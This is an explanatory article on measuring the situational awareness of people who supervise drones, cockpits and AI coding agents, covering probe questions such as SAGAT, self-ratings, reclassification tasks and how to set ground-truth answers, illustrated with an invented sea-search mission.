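# Measuring the situational awareness of people who supervise autonomous systems, with probe questions and reclassification tasks

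## What a supervisor needs to know, and the ways of measuring it

Situational awareness is knowing what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Research on it began with military pilots and has spread to air traffic control, power plants, driving and the supervision of machines that act largely by themselves. These supervisors do little of the work by hand, but they have to notice when a machine goes wrong or the mission changes. Anyone who designs their displays or decides how much to automate therefore wants to know how accurately they understand events. Researchers can't observe that understanding directly, so they either ask about it or set a task that supervisors should do well only if they understand the situation correctly.

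### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe an arrangement in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and machinery. The name comes from the office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. Many studies call the person in charge of the automation the operator, but "supervisor" describes the job better.

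A supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when the automatic control must be overridden, and learning from the outcome to plan better. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting almost continuously. It takes longer for an intervention to lead to new instructions, and longer still for the supervisor to apply lessons to the next plan.

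How much the person decides varies from system to system. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reproduces a ten-level scale that runs from fully manual operation to a computer that makes every decision and ignores the human. Two arrangements between those extremes are common with drones. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the supervisor overrules it.

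In an invented example, one person supervises four search drones at sea for 40 minutes. The drones plan and fly their own search tracks. The supervisor assigns the search areas, approves or refuses any detour to inspect an object, and can take over a drone. The map shows twelve contacts, which are objects the sensors have detected on the water. At the start, six have a label and six are marked "unknown". Reports during the mission show that four of the unknowns are life rafts or debris, but do not identify the other two.

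### How a supervisor loses track

Sheridan and Hennessy thought that some loss of awareness was unavoidable, because a complex, partly autonomous system produces more events than one person can be aware of at once. Having little to do makes the loss worse. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises the older experiments on this "out-of-the-loop" problem, which found that people who only monitor a system detect failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to work out the system's state before they can step in. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers who supervise coding agents also grow distant from the code they have to review and struggle to find even simple faults in it.

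Automation can also change what it is doing without the person noticing. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which airline pilots detected one of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated aid. In another study they review, pilots noticed only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plan. Even a supervisor who sees such a change may not understand how it affects the plan. In the sea search, a drone that turns south may have found something or may be heading home to recharge, and its track on the map looks the same either way.

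A supervisor who attends to one vehicle has less attention for the others. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched video from one aerial and one ground vehicle while the icons of targets they had already found occasionally jumped to a new place on the map. Participants missed most of these jumps, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. They also missed some while shifting their attention from one vehicle to the other.

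More automation does not always mean less awareness. In an experiment by Ruff and colleagues, also reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people controlled one, two or four drones. Their awareness was highest under management by consent, lower under manual control and lowest under management by exception. It fell in all three conditions as drones were added, most steeply under manual control. Having to approve each action may have kept people aware of events they would otherwise have missed, while flying four drones by hand left them little attention for anything else.

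### The three levels of situational awareness

Most of the field still uses the definition of situational awareness that Mica Endsley published in 1988. She restates it in her paper in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), a collection of conference papers on how to measure the concept. The definition has three parts, which she treats as levels: perception of the relevant elements in the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehension of what they mean, and projection of their status into the near future.

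In the sea search the three levels might look like this:

- **Perception:** the supervisor knows that drone 3 has left its search track and that its battery is at 30 percent.
- **Comprehension:** the supervisor understands that drone 3 is returning to recharge and that nothing is now searching the eastern area.
- **Projection:** the supervisor foresees that no drone will reach the unknown contact in that area before the 40 minutes are up, unless another one takes over.

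A person can perceive what is happening without understanding it, or do both without being able to predict what will happen next. Endsley also separates awareness from decisions, and decisions from performance, so a supervisor may understand the situation fully and still send the wrong drone. Other theorists define awareness as the continuing process of updating one's picture of the situation, and some doubt that such a broad concept can be measured at all, but most existing measures are based on Endsley's definition.

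Her levels don't specify what the supervisor should be aware of. Richard Pew, in the volume that Garland and Endsley edited, listed five subjects: space, the mission and its current goals, the state of the system, the resources still available, and what other members of the crew know and are doing. All but the last apply to someone working alone. Pew also distinguished the ideal awareness that experts would define when they had time, perhaps afterwards, from the part of it that a person could have obtained at the time. For example, an investigator might establish a week later that one of the two unsettled contacts was a raft. Nobody could have known that during the mission, so a supervisor who left it as "unknown" would have made no mistake.

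### Five families of measures

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) notes that military testers often have to show that a new system maintains or improves awareness, although they have no single standard method for measuring it. *Situation Awareness Measurement* (Salmon, Stanton and colleagues) found more than thirty techniques and examined seventeen. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) sorts the methods into six categories, two of which differ mainly in whether the task stops for the questions. Combining those two leaves five categories.

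**Self-ratings** record the supervisor's own opinion of how aware they were. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed from the way aircrew described tactical flying. In its short form, people rate three things after the task, usually from 1 to 7: the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had to give, and their understanding of the situation. The score is

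awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose a supervisor rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4, which gives a score of 5. Another supervisor with the same understanding and supply, but an easier mission with a demand of 2, scores 8. Pew objected that the score mixes awareness with workload. The example supports his objection, because the two scores differ by three points although both supervisors report the same level of understanding.

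Self-ratings are easy to collect, don't interrupt the task, and are still used. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), from Cranfield University, uses one called SART to compare the supervision of ground and aerial vehicles. But people cannot report gaps in their awareness that they don't know about. Michael Vidulich wrote in the 1995 volume that a pilot may give a high rating just before an unseen enemy shoots the aircraft down. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success in finding defects varied a great deal.

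**Observer ratings** record what an expert sees the supervisor do. On one scale described by Salmon and colleagues, the expert scores 28 behaviours of an infantry platoon leader from 1 to 5. Observers can agree fairly well. In a US Air Force study that Pew reports, squadron commanders and fellow pilots rated 200 fighter pilots, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80. Forty of the pilots then flew simulated combat in front of instructors who had not seen those ratings. The earlier ratings accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the instructors' scores. Pew thought the Air Force scale came closer to measuring combat skill than awareness. Drone supervisors are also hard to rate by observation, because one who is following everything closely and one who is daydreaming may both be sitting still in front of a screen.

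**Physiological signals** show where the eyes point or how the body and brain respond during the task. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) pursues them because they can be recorded without pausing the task or asking questions. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of brain recording while people performed a complex task or monitored automation doing it. They recorded electrical activity from 29 participants and blood-oxygen changes, measured with light, from 24. These signals are only indirect evidence of awareness. Even with eye tracking, the most direct of these methods, a person can look straight at a warning and fail to take it in.

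**Probe questions** measure what the supervisor can state about the mission. Each is a factual question, such as "Which drone is searching the eastern area?", and the answer is marked against the ground truth, the true state of the mission at the moment of asking. The supervisor answers a freeze probe with the simulation stopped and the displays blank, and a live probe with the mission running and the displays visible. The standard freeze-probe method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) uses live probes and also times the answers. *FleetScape* (2026), a recent study of drone-fleet supervision, combined SAGAT with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). It stopped the simulation at three points: during normal flight, during a GPS error, and during a GPS error while drones were returning to the landing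 pad.

**Task-based measures** record what the supervisor does. The broadest are mission results, such as the number of rafts found in the 40 minutes. Vidulich warned that these results depend on too many other things. A better missile raises a pilot's kill count without making the pilot more aware, and a calm sea would help the drone supervisor find more rafts in the same way. Narrower measures build a particular event into the mission and check whether the person responds to it. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, calls these implicit measures. He requires that both the event and the response be unambiguous, and that each form of the event call for exactly one response.

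The reclassification task is a measure of this kind, in which the event is a report that identifies an unknown contact and the response is to change the contact's label. In the sea search, a supervisor who has kept up will relabel four contacts correctly and leave two as they are. Relabelling is part of the job, so the experimenter does not have to stop the mission or ask a question. An MIT experiment with several unmanned vehicles used a similar task, called "re-designation". The task shows only whether the supervisor followed the reports about the contacts, and a supervisor could get a perfect score without knowing that drone 3 is about to run out of power. Probe questions can cover the battery and the search areas as well as the contacts.

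### Asking about knowledge and inferring it from action

With a probe, the experimenter asks what the person knows, whereas with a reclassification task the experimenter infers it from what the person does. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson, also writing in the 1995 volume, explained this central difference using a chain that runs from the displays to the user's knowledge, then to a decision, and finally to an action. Questions measure at the knowledge stage, while tasks measure the action, which also depends on workload, standing procedures, specific instructions and the person's confidence in the source.

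Their main example comes from a flight-simulator study in which two-pilot airline crews met nine staged situations and could overhear radio messages to other aircraft. In one situation, the controller failed to turn the crew towards the runway, although the crew could hear the aircraft ahead and behind receive the proper instructions. The crews' behaviour showed that they had noticed, but they did not react strongly because they were reluctant to assume that the controller had made a mistake. Scoring only decisive action would have classed them as unaware.

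Pritchett and colleagues did not think this was a reason to prefer questions. They argued that what matters in a system's final test is whether people will act correctly with it, and that testers can only guess this from a measure of knowledge. In the same study, pilots were often unwilling to act on information they had only overheard. Questions might have shown that the pilots knew the information without revealing that they did not trust it enough to use it.

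The opposite errors of inference are also possible. Suppose the report identifying contact 9 as debris comes with a prompt to update the label, and the sea-search supervisor clicks "accept" while watching drone 3. The label is now correct, but if asked a minute later what contact 9 is, with the map hidden, the supervisor may be unable to answer. Another supervisor, who reads the same report carefully but then turns to deal with drone 3 and never changes the label, can answer the question but fails the reclassification task.

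## Writing the questions and establishing the right answers

Probe questions are useful only if they cover what the supervisor needs to know. A screen for four drones may show hundreds of values, and a supervisor who can't recall most of them might still be doing the job well. Researchers use goal-directed task analysis to identify which information matters. They list the supervisor's goals, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision requires.

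### From goals to information needs

Analysts usually begin by interviewing people who know the job well. They then arrange the results in a hierarchy and work out what each decision requires at all three levels of awareness (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*). Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin did this with eight ship pilots on the Saint Lawrence and used the findings to develop a SAGAT questionnaire (*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, 2021). At MIT, Scott and Cummings (2006) analysed the job of one person aboard a warship controlling four unmanned underwater vehicles, which is closer to the sea search.

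A short analysis of the sea search might look like this:

| Goal | Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the whole zone | Which area should each drone search? | Where each drone is | Which areas no drone is covering | Which areas will still be unsearched at minute 40 |
| Keep the drones in service | Should I take over a drone? | Battery levels and warnings | Why a drone has changed course | Which drone must recharge next |
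| Identify the contacts | Should I approve a detour or change a label? | The latest report on each contact | How many contacts remain unidentified | Whether a drone can reach an unknown contact in time |

The supervisor has to know about both the sea and the drones, including the drones' planned next actions. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), which compares augmented-reality and mobile displays for people working with a robot, used three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings at each pause. The paper treats the two kinds of awareness as inseparable in that work.

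A task analysis can also list more than a good supervisor keeps in mind. In Garland and Endsley's edited volume, Richard Mogford suggested that skilled operators remember some information, look up other details when needed, and ignore the rest. When Mogford questioned trainee air traffic controllers during a pause in a simulation, they recalled aircraft positions with 86 percent accuracy but speeds with only 53 percent. Speed matters less than altitude for keeping aircraft apart, so the trainees may have been concentrating on remembering more important information. Analysts should therefore ask experts which facts they remember and which they look up, especially if the test will use freeze probes, which hide the display.

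### Eight questions for the sea search

Suppose the mission has reached minute 22. Drone 3 is flying home to recharge, and the other three are searching the north, west and south. Reports have identified contact 9 as debris and contact 2 as a raft. Four of the six original unknowns remain, including contact 11 in the east. The analysis above could then produce these questions:

| Question | Level | Correct answer | Where the answer comes from |
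|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which drones, if any, are not searching? | Perception | Drone 3 | Simulation log |
| 2. What is drone 3's battery level, in percent? | Perception | 30 (accept 25 to 35) | Simulation log |
| 3. What is contact 9, according to the latest report: raft, debris or unidentified? | Perception | Debris | Log of reports |
| 4. Why is drone 3 on its present course: to search, to inspect a contact, to recharge or to avoid another drone? | Comprehension | To recharge | The drone's current command in the log |
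| 5. Which areas, if any, have no drone searching them? | Comprehension | East | Log, with an expert rule for what counts as searching an area |
| 6. How many contacts do the reports leave unidentified? | Comprehension | Four | Log of reports |
| 7. If you give no new instructions, will a drone reach contact 11 before the mission ends? | Projection | No | Simulation run forward |
| 8. If you give no new instructions, which drone will be the next to turn back to recharge? | Projection | Drone 1 | Simulation run forward |

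The wording of one question should not give away the answer to another. A supervisor who was asked "Why has drone 3 turned back?" would learn that drone 3 was no longer searching, which is the answer to question 1. Question 4 avoids this by including "to search" among the options.

A question's level also depends on the display. Question 4 tests comprehension because the map shows only a track heading south. If the designers added the word "recharging" beside the drone, the supervisor would only have to read it, and the question would test perception.

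### The form of the answer

Yes/no questions are quick to answer, but a supervisor who knows nothing will get about half of them right. Offering four options reduces that to a quarter, provided the wrong ones are believable. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but researchers then have to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

In the 1995 volume, Endsley advised accepting any answer within a tolerance band, such as 10 miles per hour either side of an aircraft's true speed. Experts usually set these bands by judging how large an error would matter in practice. Mogford suggested that an error of 1,000 feet might be acceptable for an aircraft at 35,000 feet, with a narrower band at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser. In the sea search, a band of five percentage points either side of 30 percent is reasonable if the supervisor would make the same decision at 25 percent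 as at 35.

Mogford preferred to set the bands from evidence. Researchers would repeatedly question skilled operators during normal work and use the spread of their answers to set the bands for later tests. This would avoid demanding more precision than good operators have. But it assumes that their awareness is already good enough, so any weakness they share would become part of the standard.

Another option is to ask about direction instead of amount. Collier and Follesø, also in the 1995 volume, wrote questions for nuclear control rooms about whether a reading had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Their Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) covers 35 readings in the past, present and future, for a total of 105 questions. An operator may know that a water level is falling without being able to give the figure, and the direction is often what matters.

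The correct answer to some questions is a list of items. *FleetScape* scored such answers by dividing the number of items that appeared in both the pilot's list and the true list by the number that appeared in either list. If drones 1 and 3 have stopped and the pilot names drones 1, 2 and 3, the score is 2/3. Missing items and wrong items both lower the score, so naming every drone does not guarantee full marks.

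### Keeping the difficulty equal

If researchers want to compare two displays or two fleet sizes, the questions must be equally hard in both conditions, and using the same wording doesn't always ensure this. In FleetScape, pilots had to say which buildings had drones working on them. Their average score on this question rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen, while their scores on the other five questions fell. There were only five buildings, and with fifteen drones most of them probably had at least one. A pilot could have scored well by naming all five, so the rise may have had nothing to do with awareness.

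Counting stopped drones is probably harder in a larger fleet, because more of them can stop. That difficulty is part of the job, so a study of fleet size should capture it. But researchers testing whether a new map helps should give both groups the same mission events and pause at the same points, so that only the map differs. A pilot test also helps by identifying questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong, since these cannot show a difference between the maps.

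### A bank that people cannot predict

A supervisor who knows the questions in advance can prepare for them. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) paused a simulation with two ground vehicles five times in each run and used three questions, on perception, comprehension and projection. Three questions take little time to answer, but participants can easily learn what to expect.

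Endsley recommended drawing questions at random from a fixed bank at each pause. Choosing only the questions that seem most important would direct the supervisor's attention to those subjects when the mission resumed. Researchers who need to ask about one subject at every pause should also ask a random sample of the other questions. Otherwise, a better score on that subject may only mean that people have shifted their attention to it from other subjects.

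In SACRI, a computer selects 12 of the 105 questions at each pause, spreading them across the plant's processes and the three time frames. Substituting other drones and contacts in the eight questions above would give the sea search a larger bank too, of about thirty questions. For yes/no questions, "yes" should be correct about half the time, or a supervisor could do well by always giving the same answer.

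### Establishing the ground truth

The simplest source of ground truth is a time-stamped log of the simulation. It records each drone's position, battery level and current command, and when each report reached the supervisor. For questions 1 to 4 and 6, the researcher looks up the state at the time the question was asked.

Even a log can contain two possible answers to a question. When the GPS signal was poor in FleetScape, the simulator deliberately sent the display a position up to three metres from the drone's true one. A researcher asking where the drone was would have had to decide which position to count as correct. It is fairer to score answers against the displayed position if the aim is to find out how well someone is following the available information, but better to use the true position if the aim is to test whether the display gives people an accurate picture.

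Comprehension questions often require judgment as well. Endsley suggested that an experienced observer with access to all the information could supply the answers missing from the log. Such an observer may know more than the supervisor could have known, a problem Pew raised when he distinguished ideal from obtainable awareness. To avoid this in the sea search, the experts should see only the reports that had arrived by minute 22. It would also be sensible to have two experts answer separately before seeing the supervisor's response, and to drop any question on which they disagree.

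The right answers to projection questions are harder to establish because the supervisor can change what happens. Suppose the supervisor answers "no" to question 7 and is prompted by this to send drone 4 to contact 11. A drone then reaches the contact before minute 40, but the answer was still correct. The phrase "if you give no new instructions" solves this problem, provided the researcher finds the answer by running a saved copy of the simulation forward without any input. If the simulation includes chance events such as gusts of wind, the researcher can run it many times and keep only questions for which nearly every run gives the same answer.

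FleetScape instead marked a projection as correct if it was consistent with the reason the pilot gave. This rewards sound reasoning, but a pilot who reasoned well from a mistaken idea of where the drones were could still get full marks.

The key can also become wrong while the supervisor is answering. For example, question 6 might appear as a live probe at minute 22, when the correct answer is four. Five seconds later, a report identifies another contact as a raft, and three seconds after that the supervisor answers "three". A key fixed when the question appeared would mark this answer wrong, although the supervisor is up to date. It would also give credit to a second supervisor who missed the report and answered "four".

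Researchers can detect these cases by logging when each question is asked and answered. They can then accept both answers, which gives credit to a person who missed the report, or discard the question and lose some data. It is better not to ask a question just before a scheduled event that will change its answer. A freeze probe avoids the problem because nothing changes during the pause.

### A bank of 91 yes/no questions

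*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* combines these choices in a full experiment. Kieran Smith and colleagues had 31 participants use a simulated cockpit developed by NASA, where they watched gauges, took over when an autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies and kept fuel tanks at the right level. A goal-directed task analysis of these jobs produced 91 yes/no questions.

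The standard simulation offered few opportunities to ask about comprehension or projection, so the researchers added rules of cause and effect. For example, two warning lights represented the main and backup flight computers, and if both computers failed, the autopilot would disengage. Participants learned these rules beforehand, so a person who noticed both failures could predict that the autopilot was about to disengage rather than having to guess.

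Each participant flew for 24 minutes, divided into twelve trials of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. After each trial the screen went blank and the participant answered 18 questions drawn at random, six for each level. One perception question was whether a particular pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was increasing, and a projection question whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds if nobody changed the pumps. Each participant answered 216 questions in total, so each question in the bank came up more than twice on average.

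The difference between the levels was sometimes small. A question about whether a warning light was green counted as perception, while one about whether the same light was "nominal" counted as comprehension, though it required only the additional knowledge of which colour is normal. Another comprehension question was whether a radio session would begin within the next 30 seconds. That sounds more like projection, although a schedule on the screen helped participants answer it.

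Smith and colleagues paid participants for every correct answer and told them before each trial whether the payment would be normal or double. This was meant to vary their motivation and produce a wide range of scores. Participants also lost money for each second that part of the aircraft was outside its normal limits, which gave them a reason to keep flying properly. Payment may still have encouraged them to study for the questions. Endsley advised telling people to treat the questions as secondary to their normal task.

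The average raw score was 4.87 out of 6 at each level, where guessing alone would give 3. The researchers then adjusted the scores for difficulty. They gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and subtracted the proportion of all participants who had answered that question correctly:

adjusted score = answer (1 or 0) − proportion correct.

If 90 percent of people got a question right, a correct answer earned 0.1 points and a wrong one lost 0.9. If only 40 percent did, a correct answer earned 0.6 and a wrong one lost 0.4. This made scores from different random selections of questions easier to compare. This scoring would be less suitable for testing a display, because a question that most people get wrong may point to the fault the test is meant to find.

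Because six yes/no answers give a rough measure, the researchers averaged each score over three successive trials. They then tried to predict these averages from heart, skin, breathing, eye and brain measurements. They judged the predictions by Q², which compares the model's errors on data not used to fit it with the errors from always predicting the mean. A Q² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the mean.

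The basic models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Combining separate predictions from all six sensors raised the result for the total score to 0.41, and using only eye tracking and electrical brain activity gave 0.48. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the physiological data, the models did worse than simply predicting the average.

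The signals therefore contained some information about how well people would answer, but left at least half of the variation in the scores unexplained. Every participant's data appeared in both the training and the test sets, so the results do not show how well a model would work for someone new. Neighbouring averages also shared some trials, which may have made the predictions look better than they were. The researchers doubted that the models were ready for practical use. They acknowledged that the yes/no format probably made the awareness scores noisier than a mixture of formats would have, but asking more questions would have lengthened the pause and given people more time to forget.

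### Questions for people who supervise AI agents

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about software agents. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested an interface for following AI agents that work on long research tasks. Eight participants examined records of agent runs and answered questions about overall activity, time use, files produced, commands run, and faults. They answered 93 percent correctly with the new interface, taking an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 80 percent and 145 seconds with an ordinary dashboard. Because participants could search the records while answering, the scores measure how easily they could find the information, not how much they would have known if an agent had suddenly needed help.

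*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested people's understanding of a website's code with four types of question. These covered the names of functions and page elements, which pieces of code belonged to the program, what a function was for, and how a change to the code would affect the site. People who had used a coding agent did worse on the first three types but showed no clear difference on the fourth. The authors suggest that the fourth type may have been too easy, or that agent users understood what the website did without understanding its code. A language model wrote the questions, so faulty programs might have led to easier questions, but the accuracy of the original program had little effect on comprehension scores.

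Other studies use less direct measures. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the meaningful segments in each explanation. This can reveal knowledge that a fixed set of questions would miss, but a long explanation may still be wrong, so someone needs to check it against the agent's record. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers each supervised several coding agents at once. They reported better situational awareness with a new dashboard, but their awareness was not scored against ground truth.

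Long and colleagues' interviews with another 14 developers would provide a good start for a task analysis. Developers described missing requests for input and forgetting which agent was working on which feature. Probe questions could include "Which agents are waiting for you?" for perception and "Which tasks cannot start until agent 2 finishes?" for comprehension. A projection question might be "If you do nothing, which agent will stop next?" Researchers could get the first two answers from the agents' logs and the project plan. The third would be harder to establish, because a language model may act differently each time it runs from the same starting point. Researchers would need to repeat the run and use the question only if the same agent nearly always stopped first.

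## Pausing the mission to ask

SAGAT pauses the mission and hides the displays, so supervisors have to answer its questions from memory. But the pause interrupts their work, and they would normally have the displays to look at.

### The procedure

Endsley set out the steps in her chapter of Garland and Endsley's 1995 volume. In the sea search they would run like this:

1. **Practice.** The researcher explains how to answer each question and runs practice missions with frequent stops. Three to five stops are usually enough for people to get used to them.
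2. **Stop.** At a time the supervisor can't predict, such as minute 22, the simulation freezes and the map disappears. If several people share the mission, they all stop and answer together, without talking.
3. **Questions.** The computer draws a random set from the bank. Supervisors who are unsure should guess, and may skip a question if they don't feel able to.
4. **Resumption.** After a set time, such as two minutes, the map returns and the mission continues from the same point, even if some questions remain.
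5. **Scoring.** The researcher compares the answers with the log for minute 22, or with an expert's judgment where the log has no answer. A question that the supervisor saw but did not answer counts as wrong. Questions that never appeared do not count.

Endsley encouraged guessing because people also rely on experience and default assumptions when they make real decisions. A supervisor who has lost track of drone 3 may still know that a drone flying south at this stage is usually going to recharge.

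The Halden researchers who developed SACRI for nuclear control rooms also asked operators open questions at each stop about how they saw the situation in relation to their goals. They left these replies unscored and used them to interpret the other answers. In the sea search, such a reply might show that a supervisor had ignored the east on purpose.

### When to stop, and how often

Endsley advised pausing the mission at random times. In earlier studies with pauses at fixed times or after particular events, participants worked out the pattern and could prepare for the questions. If the sea search always paused just after a drone turned for home, supervisors would soon learn to check the other drones' batteries whenever one turned.

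She set two limits on the random times. The first stop should come no earlier than three to five minutes into the mission, so that people have time to build a picture of it, and no two stops should fall within a minute of each other. Some stops will come at busy moments and others at quiet ones, and the researcher can analyse the two separately.

Endsley had used as many as three stops in 15 minutes, and stops as long as two minutes, without finding any harm to performance. She knew of no upper limit on the number of stops. The Halden team stopped one scenario 13 times in less than two hours of running time.

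A larger question bank requires more testing. Endsley found 30 to 60 answers per question adequate for each design compared, when the same people used every design. Suppose the sea search has a bank of 30 questions and asks eight at each of three stops per mission. Each question comes up 0.8 times per mission on average, so collecting 30 answers to each would take about 38 missions with each map. A bank of only eight questions, all asked at every stop, would need ten missions per map, but the supervisors would soon learn which questions to expect.

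### Remembering, or knowing where to look

A supervisor with a good map doesn't have to remember that drone 3's battery is at 30 percent. It may be enough to know that drone 3 needs watching and that its battery level appears beside its icon. A freeze probe hides the icon, so this supervisor would get a question about the battery level wrong. Critics therefore object that freeze probes test memory as well as awareness.

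Supervisors might also forget, while the questions continue, facts they knew when the mission stopped. Endsley tested this in one of two experiments she reported in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce. People can hold unrehearsed information in short-term memory for only about 30 seconds. If their answers depended on short-term memory, errors should have increased between 30 and 60 seconds after the stop.

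Twelve former fighter pilots took part in 15 simulated air battles, with two aircraft against four in each. The simulation stopped at a random moment, and all six pilots answered the full set of questions in random order, so the delay between the stop and each question varied. Endsley could check ten of the 26 questions against the simulator's data, including those on altitude, airspeed and fuel, and had about 90 answers to each. Errors did not increase significantly with the delay on any of the ten, even after five or six minutes.

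Endsley suggested that the pilots remembered so well because the information mattered to their task, whereas memory experiments often use nonsense words. She also pointed out that they had worked on the questions continuously. A wait or another task in between might have made them forget more.

The pilots' answers didn't get worse during the stop, which addresses the worry about fading. The broader objection remains, because the experiment doesn't show how much the pilots would have known with their displays in front of them. Losing the displays would have affected the first question as much as the last.

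A partial reply to that objection is that supervisors will look something up only if they know there is a reason to. A supervisor who believes all four drones are searching will not check the east, even if the map clearly shows no drone there. Asking which areas have no drone is therefore fairer than asking for an exact battery level.

### Whether the stops disturb the mission

Stops might also change the mission, by breaking the supervisor's concentration or by giving the supervisor a rest at a difficult moment. Endsley's other experiment in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues tested whether stops affected the outcome. Twenty-five former fighter pilots, working in teams of six, flew 120 simulated battles. Thirty ran without a stop. In the other 90, the simulation stopped one, two or three times, for 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes each time.

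The stops did not significantly change how many enemy aircraft the two-aircraft side shot down or how many of its own it lost. The results did not get steadily worse with more stops or longer ones. Pilots sometimes resumed mid-sentence, and often could not remember afterwards whether there had been a stop.

People might also behave differently just because they expect questions. Endsley reported a test of this in Garland and Endsley's volume. Six former fighter pilots each flew 15 missions. They were told before five of the missions that there would be no questions, and before the other ten that there might be. Five of those ten were then paused for two minutes. The number of enemy aircraft shot down was almost the same in all three conditions. The pilots were shot down slightly more often when they expected a pause that never came, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

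Both experiments measured performance by kills and losses, but Endsley argued in the earlier volume that these results vary too much, and for too many reasons, to be a reliable sign of differences in awareness. They may be just as poor at revealing a small disturbance from the stops, especially with only six pilots. Neither experiment directly tested whether the questions changed what the pilots watched. Endsley relied on a broad bank of questions to prevent that.

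Endsley wanted more tests before ruling out an effect of the stops. She suggested running some missions, perhaps half, without stops as a check. Researchers who only need to measure awareness can avoid the problem by ending the mission at the stop.

### Pausing and blanking separately

The pause and the blank screen can have different effects. *Evaluating probe techniques and a situated theory of situation awareness* (Chiappe, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) varied them separately in simulated air traffic control. During the questions, the traffic either stopped or kept moving, and the radar display was either visible or hidden. SAGAT stops the traffic and hides the display, while a live probe does neither.

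The versions with a pause interfered least with workload and performance. Controllers apparently found it harder to answer while they still had aircraft to manage, although critics of SAGAT had worried about the interruption. Hiding the display made specific questions harder to answer, but not general ones. In a 2012 experiment that varied the same two features, both affected awareness and workload, and hiding information again did more harm to answers about particular aircraft than to answers about the traffic as a whole.

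Chiappe and colleagues then tracked controllers' eyes while the display was visible and the traffic was moving. The controllers were more likely to look at the radar when a question was specific or low in priority than when it was general or important. This fits the theory the researchers were testing, that operators leave such details on the screen to save mental effort. It also supports the memory objection for some questions. A freeze probe about one drone's exact battery level may penalize operators for sensibly leaving that detail on the screen.

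However, when the researchers changed the proportion of aircraft with newer automated tools, the probe methods that hid the display detected the resulting differences in awareness as well as the other methods did. The blank screen may therefore matter less when researchers compare two maps than when they judge whether one supervisor knows enough. Pausing with the map still visible would remove the memory problem, but anyone could then read the battery level from the screen, so the researcher would learn little without also timing the answer.

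### An example with fixed stops

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* applied the freeze method in a real room. Thirty people took part in a mock search with a four-legged robot in a maze of tables and boxes. The robot went ahead to find tables with word puzzles on them, and the participant followed and worked on each puzzle. Fifteen participants wore an augmented-reality headset that drew the robot's position and route over their view of the room, along with a small map. The other fifteen had the same information on a phone map, but also wore the headset so that the researchers could track their movements and deliver the questions in the same way.

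All participants stopped at the same three points: when a remote-control car crossed their path, when they came to an obstacle at head height, and when another person walked through the room. At each stop, the robot halted, the participant stood still, and the headset display turned white. Participants then answered six questions covering all three levels of awareness, for both the robot and the surroundings. At the first stop, for example, they had to say where the robot was and whether the car would pass in front of them or behind.

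The augmented-reality group perceived the robot's state better, but had no clear advantage on comprehension or projection, or on any level of awareness of the surroundings. The evidence for the perception advantage comes largely from one question, about where the robot was at the first stop. Thirteen of fifteen headset users answered it correctly, compared with seven of fifteen phone users. The other two perception questions about the robot showed no significant difference. The researchers thought that the question at the second stop was too easy, and that people could hear the robot nearby at the third.

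Eye tracking suggested why awareness of the surroundings did not improve. Headset users spent 35 percent of their fixation time on their small map, while phone users spent 65 percent on the phone. But headset users spent most of the time this freed looking at the graphics drawn over the room. Both groups spent about 30 percent looking at the room itself.

Fixed stops made the groups easier to compare because everyone answered questions about the same car at the same point. A researcher steered the robot along a set path so that it would be in the right place. With random stops and only one run per person, few participants would have been stopped just as the car went by.

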